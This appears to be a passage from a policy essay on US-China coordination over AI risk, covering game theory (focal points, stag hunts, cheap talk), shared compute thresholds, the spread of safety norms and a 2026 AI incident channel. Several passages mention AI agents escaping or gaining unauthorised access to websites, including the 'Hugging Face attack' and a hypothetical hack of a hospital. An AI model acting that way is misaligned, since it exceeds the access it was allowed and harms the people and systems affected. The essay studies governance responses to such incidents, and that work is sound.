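In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than one o'clock, but each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an option a focal point and applied the idea to war. He argued that enemies can both recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" leaves them to guess how much and where.

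A focal point helps parties who want to cooperate but are unsure what the others will do. The standard example of this situation is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch hares alone. The table shows one hunter's payoffs, which are the same for the other hunter.

| | The other hunts the stag | The other hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt the stag | 4 | 1 |
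| Hunt hares | 2 | 2 |

Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the other hunter will join in is above one third. If each hunter puts that chance at one quarter, both chase hares, although both would prefer to hunt the stag together. Cheap talk, a message that binds nobody and doesn't itself change the payoffs, can solve this problem. A hunter who plans to chase hares gets 2 whatever the other does, so he has no reason to lie about his plans. If he says he will hunt the stag, the other can reasonably believe him.

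Robert Aumann showed in 1990 that a small change in the payoffs can stop this from working. If a hunter catches more hares when the other is away hunting the stag, the 2 in the bottom left becomes 3. Each hunter then wants the other to hunt the stag, whatever he plans to do himself, so he will promise to hunt it either way, and his promise has a likelihood ratio of 1.

With that change, the payoffs are the same as the fearful government's in the earlier game. So even two governments that feared a catastrophe, and knew this about each other, would learn nothing from each other's promises of caution.

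People may be more trusting than Aumann's argument implies. In experiments published in 2000 by the economist Gary Charness, participants in a game of this kind usually reached the better outcome when one of them could send a message before choosing. But they had only a few dollars at stake and no history of rivalry. I expect rules that prove little to help governments mainly with matters on which neither gains by misleading the other, such as a common format for incident reports, and much less with the decision to slow down.

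### A shared compute threshold

The most promising focal point in current AI rules is the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU, and 10²⁶ in the three American state laws and in one of the tests in China's draft export controls. An American negotiator who proposed 10²⁶ could expect Chinese officials to recognise the number, and a round power of ten is easier to defend than 3 × 10²⁶, which is hard to justify over 4 × 10²⁶.

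The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations isn't much of an obstacle. An agreement that began at 10²⁶ would cover only models that all three sets of rules already single out, and the EU could keep its own duties for smaller ones.

The rules attach very different consequences to their thresholds. A Californian developer above the threshold has to publish a safety framework and report incidents, while a Chinese developer would need a licence to export the model's weights, even if the model was perfectly safe. A common threshold would settle which models the two governments should discuss but not what companies should do about them, which is much harder to agree on.

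The choice of threshold also favours one side. As of October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶, so duties at that level would at first have applied only to American companies. Duties at 10²⁵ would probably have applied to companies in both countries. Beijing therefore has reason to prefer the 10²⁶ threshold in American state law, and Washington has reason to prefer the European threshold of 10²⁵.

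Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. The governments would have to keep lowering their threshold, and a number they renegotiate every year loses much of its value as a focal point.

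### Copying without conviction

Rules can also spread because governments and companies imitate one another. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages of this process in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners first persuade a few states to adopt a norm, or standard of proper behaviour. Once roughly a third of states have done so, many others follow quickly in a "cascade". Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

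States may join during the cascade only to look respectable, without being convinced that the norm is right. In one of Finnemore and Sikkink's examples, about 60 states supported a ban on landmines in May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

Something similar has happened with AI companies' safety promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Chinese companies' commitments that December closely followed this text. Elmgren and colleagues report that China's AI safety association took up the Chinese commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. That same month, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for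 managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models.

Elmgren and colleagues see these developments as an "organic diffusion of best practices" through local institutions, without a global agreement. Whether the Chinese companies kept their promises is disputed, but the imitation could still be valuable. If Chinese and American developers describe dangerous capabilities the same way and test for them with similar methods, each can understand the other's results. The commitments may not have caused the testing, however. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab already followed foreign work and might have run the same tests even if no company had signed anything.

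The landmine treaty also shows a limit of norm diffusion, because the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A norm adopted by a hundred countries would do little about catastrophic AI risk if the two countries with the most advanced developers rejected it. Imitation between companies may be more promising, since Alibaba can adopt an American testing practice without Beijing making a concession to Washington.

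American policy has made such imitation harder in at least two ways. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of AI, part of China's AI safety association, on a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but Elmgren and colleagues expect it to discourage researchers from cooperating. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI rules and then "roll those out to the world". Yuyuantantian accuses the United States of doing this. The Seoul commitments may have spread more easily because a Chinese industry alliance could issue its own version.

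### What an incident channel needs at home

The case for rules that prove little is strongest where they create the administrative capacity an agreement needs. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as well as the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side, and they are almost identical except that the White House wrote "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI".

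Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the line.

A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident itself. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to do this work.

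A legal duty to report could make a rival government much more likely to learn of an escaped AI agent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company notices the escape with probability 0.8, and that its government, once informed, warns the rival with probability 0.7. If the company promptly informs its government only 30 percent of the time, the chance that the rival gets a warning is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 17 percent. If a legal duty raises the 30 percent to 90, the chance rises to about 50 percent. This calculation doesn't depend on what either government believes about catastrophe.

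Existing laws are poorly suited to helping governments cooperate. California's SB 53 sends reports to a state emergency office, not to the federal officials who deal with Beijing. It usually gives companies 15 days to report an incident, whereas the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days. In China, a general duty on AI companies to disclose incidents was still only part of the legislation announced in November.

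The definition of an incident matters just as much. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for the channel is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. SB 53's definition is closer to Chan's view, and under it OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese company, the American government might have had nothing to pass on until OpenAI chose to disclose the attack.

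Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so a bare denial is no evidence of one, which is Aumann's problem again. A warning is more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and explains how to shut the agents out, because a real attacker would ruin its own operation by sending one. The AI company's report to its government, with dated logs, could supply those details. A domestic reporting law can therefore make a later message to a rival more believable, even if the law was too easy to adopt to be evidence of concern.

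### The dialogue since September

Progress on the channel was slow that autumn. On 2 and 3 November, defence officials from the two countries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. A week later, Bessent said in a speech that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

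When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, AI safety competed for attention with disputes over chips and tariffs. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, amid allegations that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the scandal had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks. She added that the Chinese saw an internal fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to". A channel run by specialist staff on both sides might be disrupted less by such fights.

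The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would begin. Neither government appears to have published results from the AI dialogue round due that month.

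Even before Shenzhen, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He still saw value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. By that standard, an exchange about recent incidents and testing methods would be a reasonable success, and each government would have more to share if it required its companies to report to it.

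### When symbolic rules do harm

Abiri argues that the logic of an AI race reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". Such declarations could be worse than nothing if they make a government feel safer than it is. Suppose the real chance that a rival will be cautious is 0.3, but the rival's impressive-sounding rules lead the fearful government in the earlier game to estimate it at 0.6. The government then chooses caution, which is worth 1.9 on average given the real chance, when racing would have been worth 2.3.

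Misplaced confidence can sometimes help, though. If two fearful governments both overestimate each other's caution, both will be cautious, and each will get 4 instead of 2. The danger is that only one of them makes this mistake, or that the other was never concerned about catastrophic risk.

Trump and Xi reached an unwritten understanding in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions, which could create dangerous false confidence. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Both armies could then claim to keep humans involved while officers approved whatever the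 software suggested.

Weak rules may also reduce the political will to pass stronger ones. A legislature that has just passed an AI safety law may feel that it has dealt with the problem, and a president can point to a voluntary accord when critics ask for binding rules. The experience of American states is some evidence against this. Illinois added independent audits to California's approach within a year, and Governor Newsom proposed stricter rules after the Hugging Face attack exposed the gaps in SB 53. The risk is greater with a federal law that sets weak duties and stops the states from adding stronger ones.

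Unenforced rules can also confirm a rival's cynicism. If American AI agents hacked a Chinese hospital today and Beijing learned of it from a newspaper, American officials could plausibly say that they had no working procedure for reporting it. If they had already announced that a reporting channel was open, their silence would look like a decision to hide the attack. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited even after the two countries agreed to restore it.

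*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore calls for governments to talk regularly. Officials could first use the channel for minor incidents, such as an agent that probed a foreign website without doing damage. If those messages went unanswered, each government would at least find out before it needed the channel in an emergency.
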